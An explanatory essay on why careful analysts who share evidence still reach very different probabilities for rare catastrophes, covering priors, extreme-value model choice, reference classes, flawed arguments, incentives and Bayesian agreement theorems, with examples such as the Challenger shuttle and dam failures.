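# Why careful analysts with shared evidence still diverge on catastrophic tail probabilities

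## Tail probabilities and four sources of disagreement

Competent people who have read the same data often give very different estimates of the chance of a rare disaster. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers in the same program put it at 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

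A gap that wide can have four sources. The two groups may have held different beliefs about the machine before they looked at its record (priors), described it with different equations (model structure), or compared it with different sets of past cases (reference classes). Or one group may have had reasons to want a low number (incentives). In real disputes these causes usually occur together, but each can produce a large gap by itself.

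### Terms

A *tail probability* is the chance that an outcome is at least as extreme as some level it rarely reaches. The name comes from the thin end of a probability curve. For yearly losses, insurers speak of an *exceedance probability*, the chance that losses in a year reach or pass a stated amount. They often express this as a *return period*, which is one divided by the annual exceedance probability, so a loss with a 1% annual chance is a 100-year loss. If the years are independent, a 100-year loss has a 26% chance of occurring at least once in 30 years and a 37% chance of not occurring in a full century, though the phrase misleads people into expecting one every 100 years.

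A *probable maximum loss* is the loss that, according to a model, has a stated annual chance of being exceeded, such as 1 in 50. Texas law requires the state's coastal windstorm insurer to have enough funds to cover its 50-year probable maximum loss. In *2026 Funding*, the insurer's chief actuary, James Murphy (2025), asked a committee how to weight four models that disagreed about the size of that loss.

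The *spread* is the ratio or difference between the highest and lowest estimates of the same quantity. For the shuttle, it was a factor of 1,000. A spread is puzzling only when the analysts have *shared evidence*, meaning data and arguments that all of them have read.

An analyst's *prior* is their probability distribution before taking the evidence into account, and the *posterior* is their distribution afterwards. Bayes' rule gives the posterior by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescaling the results to sum to one. *Model structure* means the equations, variables and distribution shapes that the analyst chooses, but not the numbers obtained by fitting them to data. A *reference class* is the set of past cases that the analyst treats as similar enough to supply a base rate. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which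 probability distribution is right, as distinct from uncertainty within one distribution. A gambler at a fair roulette wheel is uncertain only about where the ball will land, while one who suspects the wheel is biased, but doesn't know how, also faces ambiguity.

Bayes' rule shows why the shuttle's flights did so little to bring the two groups together. Challenger's last flight was the program's 25th. If the chance of loss was 1 in 100 on every flight, the probability that the first 24 would all be safe was 79%. If the chance was 1 in 100,000, 24 safe flights were practically certain. Those flights therefore favored the managers' figure by a factor of only about 1.3, which should hardly change anyone's estimate. The loss of the 25th then favored the engineers' figure by a factor of 1,000. Counting losses does leave out other evidence. Feynman complained that the rocket seals had already eroded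 on earlier flights and that officials took the survival of those flights as a sign of safety. Where disasters are rare, the decisive observation usually arrives late or never, and until then much of the estimate has to come from the analyst's own judgment.

### Priors

Suppose three analysts want to estimate the annual rate, λ, of a kind of disaster that has not occurred in 80 years of observation. All three assume that these disasters occur independently at a constant rate (a Poisson process), so they agree that the probability of 80 years without one is e^(−80λ). They differ only in their priors for λ.

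Gamma distributions are convenient priors for this problem, with density proportional to λ^(a−1) e^(−bλ). After n events in T years, the posterior is also gamma, with shape a + n, rate b + T and mean (a + n)/(b + T). The parameter b therefore works like a number of years the analyst has already observed.

- The first analyst uses a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally plausible (a = 1, b = 0). The posterior mean is 1/80, or 1.25% a year.
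- The second uses the Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√λ (a = 0.5, b = 0). The mean is 0.5/80, or 0.63%.
- The third holds a prior worth 1,000 earlier event-free years (a = 1, b = 1,000). The mean is 1/1,080, or 0.09%.

The three analysts estimate return periods of 80, 160 and 1,080 years from the same blank record. The third analyst would have more evidence than the others if the 1,000 years came from, say, sediment layers that the other two had never seen. But the others may have seen the layers and doubted that they would preserve a trace of the disaster, or the third analyst's prior may rest on a general sense that the world is stable. In either case, the analysts share the same evidence and still disagree. Theorems on rational agreement assume that everyone starts with the same prior, and an 80-year record with no disasters does not provide one.

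Analysts also have no neutral prior to fall back on. A flat prior on the event rate λ is not flat on the waiting time between events, so using one to express ignorance about the rate implies an assumption about the waiting time. Harold Jeffreys wanted a rule that gives compatible answers however the quantity is expressed. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends the 1/√λ prior on that ground, but concedes that no further statistical principle decides the matter. *Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) considers three priors with some claim to be free of subjective influence: the flat prior, 1/√λ, and 1/λ. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) notes that 1/λ yields no proper posterior when the event count is zero, a fact Jeffreys overlooked. Zero is the typical count for catastrophes. With that count, the flat prior gives a posterior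 mean rate twice that of 1/√λ.

The flat and Jeffreys answers stay a factor of two apart after 800 quiet years, just as after 80, because both shrink at the same pace. The ratio falls to 4 to 3 after one event, and after ten the answers differ by about 5%. The gap between the third analyst and the first does narrow with quiet years, but the ratio takes 1,000 of them to fall from 13.5 to 2.

*Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) gives the rule of thumb that the prior can strongly influence the result when the true probability is around one divided by the number of observations, or smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the prior has a mean of 1 in 1,000 but the weight of only ten observations, so most of its probability lies near zero. Even when the true value was exactly 1 in 1,000, the resulting intervals contained it only about 10% of the time. Applying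 that prior to the 80 quiet years, with each year counted as one observation, gives an estimate of 0.011%. The third analyst above also started from a mean of 1 in 1,000 but ended at 0.09%. Two people who would both have said "about 1 in 1,000" beforehand can therefore differ by a factor of eight without either having misread the evidence.

### Model structure

Most disasters also have a size. Records of floods or storm losses tend to hold a fair number of moderate events and none of the terrible ones, so the analyst fits a curve to the moderate events and follows it outward. The standard curve is the generalized Pareto distribution. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, explain why: under mild conditions, the amounts by which observations pass a high enough threshold follow this distribution approximately, whatever the original data looked like.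 If X is the amount by which an event passes the threshold, then

P(X > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and the shape parameter ξ sets how quickly the tail falls. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−x/σ). When ξ is positive, the tail falls like a power of x, which is much slower. When ξ is negative, no event can exceed −σ/ξ.

Suppose the annual chance of passing the threshold is 10% and σ = 1. Multiplying the formula by 0.1 then gives the annual chance of an event at least x units above the threshold.

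| Shape ξ | 2 units above | 10 units above | Return period at 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 0.0005% | about 220,000 years |
| 0.2 | 1.9% | 0.04% | about 2,400 years |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 0.18% | about 560 years |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of 1.7 at 2 units and by a factor of almost 400 at 10 units.

But the data all lie at the near end of the tail. Eighty years at 10% a year yield about eight events above the threshold. If ξ is 0, roughly one of the eight should land more than 2 units above it; if ξ is 0.4, roughly two should. Nobody can distinguish those cases using a single record. In large samples, the usual (maximum likelihood) estimate of ξ has variance (1 + ξ)²/n for n exceedances, so with n = 8 and ξ = 0.2 the standard error is about 0.42, wider than the whole range in the table. Belzile and Davison want at least 20 or so exceedances before anyone fits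 the curve at all. Reducing the standard error to 0.1, so that 0.2 and 0.4 are two standard errors apart, would take about 144 exceedances, or 1,440 years of data at this rate. The eight events are just as compatible with ξ = −0.1, which would make an event more than 10 units above the threshold impossible.

Strictly speaking, ξ is a parameter that can be fitted to data, but an analyst who picks an exponential curve has set it to zero before looking at the data. Eight events are too few to show whether that choice is wrong, so the estimated probabilities in the far tail depend largely on the chosen family of curves rather than on the data.

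Lowering the threshold gives the analyst more data, but it helps less than it seems to, because the formula is only an approximation for high thresholds and a low one lets in ordinary events that may follow some other law. *Characterization of the frequency of extreme events by the Generalized Pareto Distribution* illustrates this with earthquakes. Fitting 4,985 events gave a standard deviation of 0.036 for the shape parameter ξ, while fitting only the largest ones gave 0.156. The smaller figure mostly reflects the many small and intermediate earthquakes, which carry little information about the giant ones. With the larger, more realistic uncertainty, the two ends of the 90% range for ξ gave tail probabilities that differed by a factor of 14, even within one team's analysis using one assumed family of distributions.

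Careful analysts therefore also differ on the threshold. Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing it and note that analysts often ignore the uncertainty this choice brings. Estimates also depend on the method used. For summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016, the Hill estimator, a popular method that assumes a heavy tail, gave 100-year rainfall levels that rose steadily as more data were included, while the levels from maximum likelihood stayed about constant. Even an analyst who has picked the correct family can expect some error in small samples. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) reports 13,000 simulations with samples of 20 to 50 observations, in which the maximum likelihood estimates of ξ were biased although the assumed model was true.

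### Reference classes

In both examples so far, everyone used the same record. A hypothetical earthfill dam was built on limestone in 1935, and its owners added a modern spillway in 1990. To estimate its annual chance of failure, an engineer looks up similar dams. A dam-year is one dam standing for one year.

| Class | Dam-years | Failures | Annual failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All large dams | 500,000 | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
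| Earthfill dams from before 1940 | 20,000 | 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Dams with a modern spillway | 40,000 | 2 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Pre-1940 earthfill dams on limestone with a modern spillway | 180 | 0 | no failures yet |

The dam belongs to all of these classes, so two engineers can do the arithmetic correctly and still disagree. One who thinks age and material matter most will say 1 in 2,000, and a colleague who thinks failures mostly come from water running over the top will say 1 in 20,000.

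This is the reference class problem. The probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, and any event can be classified in many ways. Philosophers had usually treated this as a difficulty for frequentists, who define a probability as a frequency within some class. Alan Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the other main interpretations of probability also face versions of it, at least when they are substantive enough to guide inference and action. He proposes treating conditional probability as the basic notion. The dam then has one probability of failure *given* that it is an old earthfill dam and another *given* that it has a modern spillway, and the two don't contradict each other. This resolves the metaphysical puzzle about which probability is the real one, but Hájek concedes that the owner still has the practical problem of deciding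 which conditional probability to act on.

Narrower classes fit the dam better but provide less evidence about rare events. The narrowest class in the table is a natural choice because it takes in everything the engineer knows about the dam, but it has only 180 dam-years and no failures. The obvious estimate is therefore zero, which nobody believes. A true rate as high as 1 in 60 a year would still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures, so the record is compatible with anything from near-perfect safety to a risk high enough to justify draining the dam this week. A single failure would have raised the estimate from zero to 1 in 180. Narrowing the class further eventually leaves only the dam itself, which has never failed.

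The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised taking the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That rules out the bottom row, but the second and third rows both have tolerable statistics, and neither class contains the other. Analysts must also judge how many failures make statistics reliable. In practice, engineers often compromise by starting from the rate in a broad class and adjusting it with data from the narrow class. They then have to decide how much weight to give the broad class, which is a choice of prior.

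A later paper, *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, argues that someone who predicts many individual probabilities at once can use statistical tools to reduce the reference class problem efficiently. An insurer with a million drivers is in that position. The paper accepts that these tools cannot solve the problem for an individual case, and a one-off catastrophe is an individual case.

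The shuttle dispute was partly a disagreement over reference classes. The range safety officer counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might get the figure below 1 in 100, though probably not to 1 in 1,000. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew and that a crewed vehicle was different. The objection has some merit, since people do build crewed vehicles with more care. But Feynman noticed that the officials rejected the historical record of rockets and then appealed to history themselves, citing the high success rate of crewed missions, a smaller and more favorable reference class.

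### When the argument itself may be wrong

Some risk estimates do not come from counting cases at all. They come from a chain of scientific reasoning, and the number at the end can be extremely small. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, ask what a reader should believe after seeing a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the report's argument is sound. Then

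P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The report gives only P(X|A). Suppose a reader sees only a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is seriously flawed, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The first term is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure, and nearly all of it comes from the case in which the argument is flawed.

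Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is an optimistic guess for the chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals got the scrutiny that the top ones get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They sort possible flaws by whether they are in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was at fault when he put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody knew of radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant physics but left one reaction out of their model, so the yield was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error that confused imperial and metric units.

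Nearly any value of P(X|not A) raises a risk estimate of one in a billion, because there is almost no room below it and a great deal above. For an estimate of 30%, a flawed argument could just as well have overstated the risk. Ord and colleagues agree that the doubt never goes away, but independent arguments reduce it, since all of them would have to fail together. They praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for using such arguments. Any black holes the collider produced should decay. If they do not, they should be unable to shed their charge. If that is also wrong, the survival of dense stars shows that they grow too slowly to matter.

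The weak spot is P(X|not A), because a reader who can't rely on the argument has to fall back on a prior. Given the same 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw, a reader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if the argument fails gets a total of 1 in 10,000, while a reader who puts it at one in a million gets about two in a billion. They differ by a factor of 50,000 even though they agree on the report and on how reliable reports are. One of the paper's own cases shows that a flaw need not mean danger. An earlier collider had run for five years under a safety argument that treated the Earth's survival as evidence, although no one would be around to observe the alternative. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom repaired the argument in 2005, and their version put the risk below one in a trillion a year, lower than the original bound of two in a billion. The formula is sound and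 the warning is good, but the formula gives a definite number only to someone who already has a view of how likely catastrophe is when the experts are mistaken.

### Incentives

The remaining source of disagreement is that analysts and their employers can gain or lose from the answer. A low figure keeps a program flying, while a high one may sell reinsurance or draw attention to a cause. Ord and colleagues mention the wish for a "positive" result as a likely cause of bias in risk models, both for advocates who hope to find safety and for protesters who hope to find danger. Legislators take this possibility seriously. Murphy's memo records that Texas forbids its windstorm insurer to buy reinsurance from a firm that helped run the model used to determine how much protection the insurer needs.

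Feynman collected widely differing estimates of the probability that the shuttle's main engines would fail. NASA management said 1 in 100,000. Engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and NASA's own engineers, who reported to that management, said 1 in 300. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA said 1 or 2 in 100. The order of the estimates may reflect how much each party had at stake.

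The list of estimates does not prove that anyone was dishonest, because honest people could have produced the same one. Managers may have been thinking of the record of crewed flight, a different reference class. The manufacturer may have modeled the faults it knew about and left out unknown ones. Feynman's own account supports both readings. He wrote that management exaggerated the reliability of its product "to the point of fantasy", whether for internal or external consumption, but also that officials had fooled themselves, which would make their belief sincere. The engineers' apparent lack of a motive did not make them right, either. According to collectSPACE, a later NASA safety study put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine missions and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, far above what either camp had said. Those figures also depend on a model, and they imply only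 about a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights safely.

In the example of 80 years without an event, someone with a stake in the matter might report a rate of 1 in 100,000. An honest analyst could reach the same rate from a prior equivalent to 99,920 earlier event-free years. Some gamma prior can justify any other reported rate too, though rates above 1.25% require a larger shape parameter. An extreme figure may need a prior that is hard to defend, which is a fair reason to distrust the figure, but we can't tell from this whether the analyst was biased or just badly mistaken.

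Psychologists and political scientists call this the problem of observational equivalence. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, explain that people who believe something because they want to will respond to new information much as people who believe it because of what they learned earlier. Even an outsider who knows someone's beliefs before and after cannot check the change against Bayes' rule without knowing how that person interprets the information. To detect a motive, researchers have to vary it, for instance by randomly assigning people a side, as Little and Nunnari did, and see whether their estimates shift with the assigned side.

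## When shared evidence should produce agreement

Two people with the same prior and the same evidence have the same posterior, because Bayes' rule determines it from these two inputs. Real analysts never have quite the same evidence. They may have read the same reports, but one has spent ten years inspecting dams and the other knows the people who built the model. *Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) proved that even with such private knowledge, two people with the same prior must have the same posterior if their posteriors are common knowledge. This means that each knows both posteriors, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

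### Aumann's theorem

Suppose two people start from the same prior and then each receive some private information. If their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, those posteriors are equal. A fact is *common knowledge* when both people know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with two people, here called Ruth and Carl, and four equally likely states of the world, a, b, c and d. The event in question happens in states a and d, and the true state is a. Each person's information divides the states into groups (a *partition*). Each learns which group contains the true state but can't tell the states within that group apart.

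| | Groups | What the person learns | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | {a, b} and {c, d} | a or b | 1/2 |
| Carl | {a, b, c} and {d} | a, b or c | 1/3 |

Ruth knows that Carl's answer is 1/3, since a and b are both in his larger group. Carl knows that Ruth's answer is 1/2, since she would give it in either of her groups. So they know each other's posteriors and still differ. But the posteriors are not common knowledge, because Carl can't rule out state c, in which Ruth would not know whether his answer was 1/3 or 1.

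Ruth and Carl now state their probabilities in turn. Ruth says 1/2, and Carl learns nothing new from this. Carl says 1/3, which rules out d, because in d he would have said 1. Ruth says 1/2 again. If the state were c, she would now know it and would say 0, so Carl rules out c and moves to 1/2 himself.

To prove this, let P be the smallest event that is common knowledge (here, after the announcements, {a, b}). P is made up of whole groups from Ruth's partition, and her posterior must be the same number, q₁, in each group, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The prior probability of the event they are estimating, given P, is a weighted average of her posteriors in those groups, so it is also q₁. By the same reasoning, that probability equals Carl's posterior, q₂. Since they share the prior, q₁ = q₂.

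Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that this kind of exchange always ends in agreement if both people have finitely many groups. For any n, they can construct a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 rounds and agree only in round n, so a stalemate doesn't prove that someone is being unreasonable.

Two analysts can agree without having used everything they know. Suppose a floodgate jams if two switches are in the same position, each switch is equally likely to be up or down, and Ruth has seen one while Carl has seen the other. Both put the chance of a jam at 1/2, so they agree at once, although together they could work out for certain whether the gate will jam. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such cases are rare. If each switch were up 51% of the time, Ruth would say 51% if she had seen hers up and 49%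 if she had seen it down, so Carl could tell its position from her estimate.

### Which assumptions fail for rare catastrophes

In the example used from here on, Ruth puts the chance of some catastrophe at 20% and Carl puts it at 0.1%. They have read the same material and told each other their numbers.

Common knowledge requires an infinite chain of "she knows that he knows", which nobody completes. *Are Disagreements Honest?* (Cowen and Hanson, 2004) reviews later work in which near-certainty replaces common knowledge, and small doubts then allow only small differences. However, these differences are in percentage points. Suppose Ruth would settle on 0.1% if she were sure that she and Carl understood each other, but sees a 1% chance that they don't. Her estimate is a weighted average of the two cases, so the doubt can raise it to 1.1% at most. An increase of one percentage point would be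 trivial for a coin toss, but here it multiplies her estimate by eleven. A 1% doubt still can't raise her estimate to 20%, which would take about a 20% chance of a misunderstanding.

The theorem also requires trust. If Ruth thinks that Carl's employer wants a low number, she has no reason to treat 0.1% as his belief. She might also think he is sincere but biased. Aumann allowed that people who respect each other's abilities may still suspect each other of systematic errors. In *Diverging Opinions*, Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012) ran an experiment in which the subjects had enough information to agree but kept disagreeing. The subjects used information properly when they saw it directly, but discounted it when it reached them through other people's actions. Andreoni and Mylovanov suggest that the subjects were too skeptical of other people's decision-making. In ordinary forecasting, results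 eventually show whether such skepticism is fair, but rare catastrophes usually don't provide enough results to tell.

A probability on its own also doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. In another of Aumann's examples, two people start with a uniform prior on a coin's bias. One sees three heads and a tail, the other sees one head and three tails, and their posteriors for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. They would have reached the same two numbers if each had seen only a single toss, so neither can tell how much weight to give the other's probability. In theory, further rounds of announcements would resolve this. It is harder when priors also differ, as they do in the population that *Public Disagreement* models. A listener then has to guess how much of a stated 20% comes from information and how much from the speaker's prior. Careful analysts avoid much of this problem by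 exchanging their reasons as well as their numbers.

Real people also make mistakes in reasoning, which the theorem rules out. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers agents who would like to be Bayesians with a common prior but lack the computing power. If they meet some simple consistency conditions, they can knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree about the size of an average error, which doesn't depend on the state of the world. More information about dams or viruses would not resolve that second disagreement.

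All of these failures matter, but analysts can reduce most of them by talking longer and more openly. Even complete candor, however, will not give analysts with different priors a common prior, and estimates of rare events depend heavily on the prior.

### Must rational people share a prior?

The economist John Harsanyi thought that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, so every difference of opinion comes from a difference in information. Aumann remarked that his agreement theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other do "disagree heartily", though suspicions of bias could also explain that.

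Cowen and Hanson argue that common priors is the only assumption that makes a big difference when dropped, so they look there for the source of persistent disagreement. They ask whether people who disagree meet the standards they apply to others, without trying to settle which priors are rational. They call a disagreement dishonest if it comes mainly from a failure to meet those standards.

Cowen and Hanson argue that people can't be born with opinions on everything they later argue about, because DNA has too little room. But it has room for one belief, "I reason better than other people", and that belief, combined with the random effects of mood and framing on first impressions, is enough to produce endless disputes. The evidence that people hold it includes a survey in which 94% of university professors rated themselves better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people readily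 criticize self-flattering beliefs in others. They conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, usually through self-deception rather than lying.

Hanson (2006) proves in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes* that Bayesians who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors. Suppose Ruth accepts that she would have had Carl's prior if she had gone to a different graduate school, and that the choice of school had nothing to do with how likely the catastrophe is. It is then hard to see why she should keep her own prior.

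One reply is that a prior, like a taste, can't be wrong. Cowen and Hanson object that if any prior will do, almost any belief is rational. A better reply comes from the economist Faruk Gul, who doubted that a common prior makes sense when there was never a stage before the private information arrived (mentioned in Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016, *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*). Ruth and Carl were never without information, so each one's "prior" is a reconstruction, and it isn't obvious that the two reconstructions have to match.

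The charge of dishonesty also fits some disagreements much better than others. When one analyst uses a flat prior on the event rate and another uses the Jeffreys prior, neither is claiming to be the better thinker, and Cowen and Hanson allow that disagreements of this kind can be honest. But the choice between those two priors changes the estimate by only a factor of two. To get 200 times below the flat-prior estimate from 80 quiet years, Carl would need a prior equivalent to almost 16,000 further event-free years. He may have grounds for such a prior, but he should be able to say what they are.

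### What more data would do

Economists usually defend common priors by arguing that enough shared data should bring people's beliefs together, wherever they start. The mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a strong version of this in 1962. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* notes that their setting reverses Aumann's, in which people share a prior but see different things. In Blackwell and Dubins's setting, people start with different priors and watch the same stream of observations.

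The priors must still agree on which events are possible, as Miller and Sanchirico (1996) describe the condition in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*. If Ruth and Carl each give zero probability to exactly the same events, both can be certain that their opinions will merge, meaning that the largest gap between their probabilities across all future events will shrink to zero.

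Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, deny that rationality requires people to agree on which possibilities have probability zero. With infinitely many possibilities, people often cannot avoid giving some of them probability zero, and there is no rule for choosing which. Such agreement is also a strange measure of how close two people's views are, because people who put an event at 1% and 99% can agree in this sense, while people who put it at zero and one in a million do not.

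For catastrophes, a more practical problem is how long agreement takes. The QuantEcon lecture simulates two observers of a repeated trial, one who initially expects the event in about 11% of trials and one who expects it in 89%. There were 80 runs, with the true frequency drawn from the first observer's prior. The gap between the observers' forecasts of the whole future, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell below 0.3 by the 500th observation in only 14% of runs and by the 2,000th in 68%. Agreement was slowest in the runs where the event happened less than 0.4% of the time.

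After n trials without an event, the two observers' probabilities for the next trial are 1/(9 + n) and 8/(9 + n), so one stays eight times the other. The flat and Jeffreys estimates stay a factor of two apart through any number of quiet years for the same reason.

Something similar happens to Ruth and Carl if the question is a single yes-or-no hypothesis. Ruth's odds are 1 to 4 and Carl's are 1 to 999, so hers are about 250 times his. If they agree on how strongly each piece of evidence favors the hypothesis, Bayes' rule multiplies both odds by the same number, so the ratio doesn't change. Evidence favoring safety by 1,000 to 1 would lower Ruth's probability to 0.025% and Carl's to one in a million. Their opinions would have merged in Blackwell and Dubins's sense, since the gap would be only a fortieth of a percentage point. But if each paid for protection in proportion to the risk, Ruth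 would still pay about 250 times as much. Strong enough evidence for the catastrophe would bring them to agree. Evidence favoring it by 1,000 to 1 would raise their probabilities to 99.6% and 50%, and another factor of 1,000 would raise both to at least 99.9%, but for many catastrophes only the event itself would provide evidence that strong.

### When the meaning of the evidence is uncertain

In that calculation, Ruth and Carl agreed on what the evidence meant. Acemoglu and colleagues show that convergence depends heavily on such agreement. Merging guarantees agreement about future observations, but people usually care about what those observations are evidence of. Ruth and Carl could agree on how many near misses a plant will have next year and still disagree about whether near misses are a sign of danger.

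In a version of their model, a plant is either dangerous or safe, and each inspection either produces a warning or doesn't. Ruth is almost sure that warnings will turn up in 70% of inspections if the plant is dangerous and 30% if it is safe. Carl is almost sure that the figures are 72% and 28%. Each leaves a tiny probability that the inspections are uninformative and warnings could turn up at any frequency.

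After a million inspections, the warning rate is 70%. This is exactly what Ruth expected of a dangerous plant, so her probability of danger rises from 20% to nearly 100%. Carl expected either 72% or 28%. With so many inspections, chance can't explain the difference, so he concludes that the inspections are uninformative and goes back to 0.1%. If the rate had been 72%, Carl would have become nearly certain of danger and Ruth would have stayed at 20%. In Acemoglu and colleagues' example, the priors are 1/3 and 2/3, and the two people's final probabilities differ by about 1/3 or more, whatever the frequency. Before the data arrive, each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other will not.

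People do stop trusting evidence when it departs too far from what they thought possible. Carl may seem silly for throwing away a million inspections over two percentage points, but Acemoglu and colleagues give a better example. Nuclear residue at three sites in a country would look like proof of a secret weapons program, while residue at every site tested would suggest that the instruments were wrong.

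The result is also less extreme when the two people's expectations tail off gradually. If they follow a thin-tailed curve such as the normal distribution, the two people still come to agree despite small doubts about what the signals mean. With a fat-tailed curve such as the Pareto, some disagreement remains, and it depends on how much their expectations differed. For example, if both people start at 50% that a plant is dangerous, their curves might fall with the inverse square of the distance from the warning rate each expects. If they expect rates of 80% and 70% in a dangerous plant, they end up about 4 points apart. If they expect 90% and 60%, the gap is 26 points. Fat tails are the natural choice for someone who is unsure of the model, since a normal distribution with an unknown variance becomes fat-tailed.

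Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubts are small, two people's beliefs can stay close for a long time before they diverge. So their theorem does not explain why Ruth and Carl differ after eight events, but it does mean they might still disagree after eight thousand.

With little data, disagreement can grow in a simpler way. In an example from Nielsen and Stewart, two experts forecast an election with four candidates, two from each party. One expert thinks a certain candidate is the weakest of the four, and the other thinks the same candidate is the strongest. When they learn that this candidate has won the party's primary, and who won the other primary, the first expert's probability that the party will win the general election falls from 42% to 33%, and the second's rises from 58% to 67%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly. Opinions move apart like this when one person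 thinks the news is more likely if the hypothesis is true and the other thinks it is less likely. This may be why the shuttle's eroded seals reassured officials and alarmed Feynman.

### Does the evidence support only one answer?

The philosopher Roger White defends *uniqueness*, the view that a body of evidence supports exactly one rational degree of belief in a claim. He imagines a pill that gives whoever takes it one of two opposite beliefs at random. If the evidence permitted both beliefs, taking the pill would be as good a way to form an opinion as studying the evidence, which seems absurd. If White is right, at least one of Ruth and Carl has misjudged the evidence. But uniqueness alone doesn't let them work out who, and there is no agreed method for finding the one rational probability of a catastrophe that has never happened.

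*Permissivists*, including Miriam Schoenfield, think the same evidence can support more than one rational response, because people can reasonably weigh it by different standards. Schoenfield replies to the pill example that people regard their own standards as a good guide to the truth, so a belief they reach by those standards doesn't seem arbitrary to them, as one caused by a pill would. This view allows Ruth and Carl both to be rational, but it doesn't show that they are. A permissivist could accept 1% and 3% as reasonable responses to the same evidence and still doubt that 20% and 0.1% could both be.

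Adam Elga and David Christensen think Ruth should revise her estimate a lot when she learns that Carl, whom she considers as careful and well informed as she is, says 0.1%. In Christensen's standard example, two friends who are equally good at arithmetic divide a restaurant bill in their heads and get $43 and $45. Neither should keep trusting their own figure just because it is theirs. Giving Ruth's and Carl's views equal weight produces about 10% if they average the probabilities and about 1.6% if they take the midpoint of their log odds, so people who accept equal weighting still need to choose a formula for pooling.

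Thomas Kelly objects that giving both estimates equal weight ignores the evidence Ruth and Carl started with. If that evidence supports 0.1%, then Carl read it correctly and Ruth didn't, so Ruth should revise her estimate more than Carl should revise his. This seems right from the outside, but it isn't much help to Ruth and Carl, who each believe they read the evidence correctly.

Nielsen and Stewart question the debate's premise. Christensen treats a peer's disagreement as evidence that one has made a mistake, but if two rational people can start from different priors and finish apart, their disagreement might not indicate a mistake. How far Ruth should move therefore depends on whether she thinks Carl started from the same prior as she did. If she does, a 200-fold difference is alarming and she should move a lot. If she knows he started from a different one, she already had reason to expect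 a low number from him.

The restaurant case is also unusually easy because the friends know each other's record at arithmetic and can check the answer with a calculator. Elga accepts that in messier disputes people often disagree about so many connected questions that they don't regard each other as equally reliable on the topic. Ruth and Carl probably also disagree about how far to trust models and how well institutions respond to warnings. Each could then decline to treat the other as a peer, but this comes close to the self-favoring prior that Cowen and Hanson criticize, unless Ruth has a reason to doubt Carl besides their disagreement.

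### Telling a rational gap from a failure

Ruth and Carl can both be fully rational and stay at 20% and 0.1% if they have different priors, or if they disagreed beforehand about what the evidence would mean. In either case, they should be able to explain each other's numbers. Cowen and Hanson note that Bayesians with different priors fully anticipate their disagreements, because each knows what the other would conclude from the same information. So if Ruth can adopt Carl's starting assumptions, work through the evidence and arrive at 0.1%, their disagreement may well be rational. If his number surprised her, she learned something from it and should have changed her own estimate at least a little.

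If Ruth and Carl claim to share a prior, the standard is stricter. Cowen and Hanson cite Hanson's result that Ruth should then be unable to predict, from what she has told Carl, whether his next estimate will be above or below hers. Real people make that prediction easily, and forecasters who barely change their estimates during a debate, as in one on AI risk, are presumably easy to predict too. Such people either have different priors or are not taking in what they hear. Analysts also go wrong when they decide what a near miss means only after seeing which interpretation helps their case, or when they dismiss a critic for a bias they excuse in themselves.

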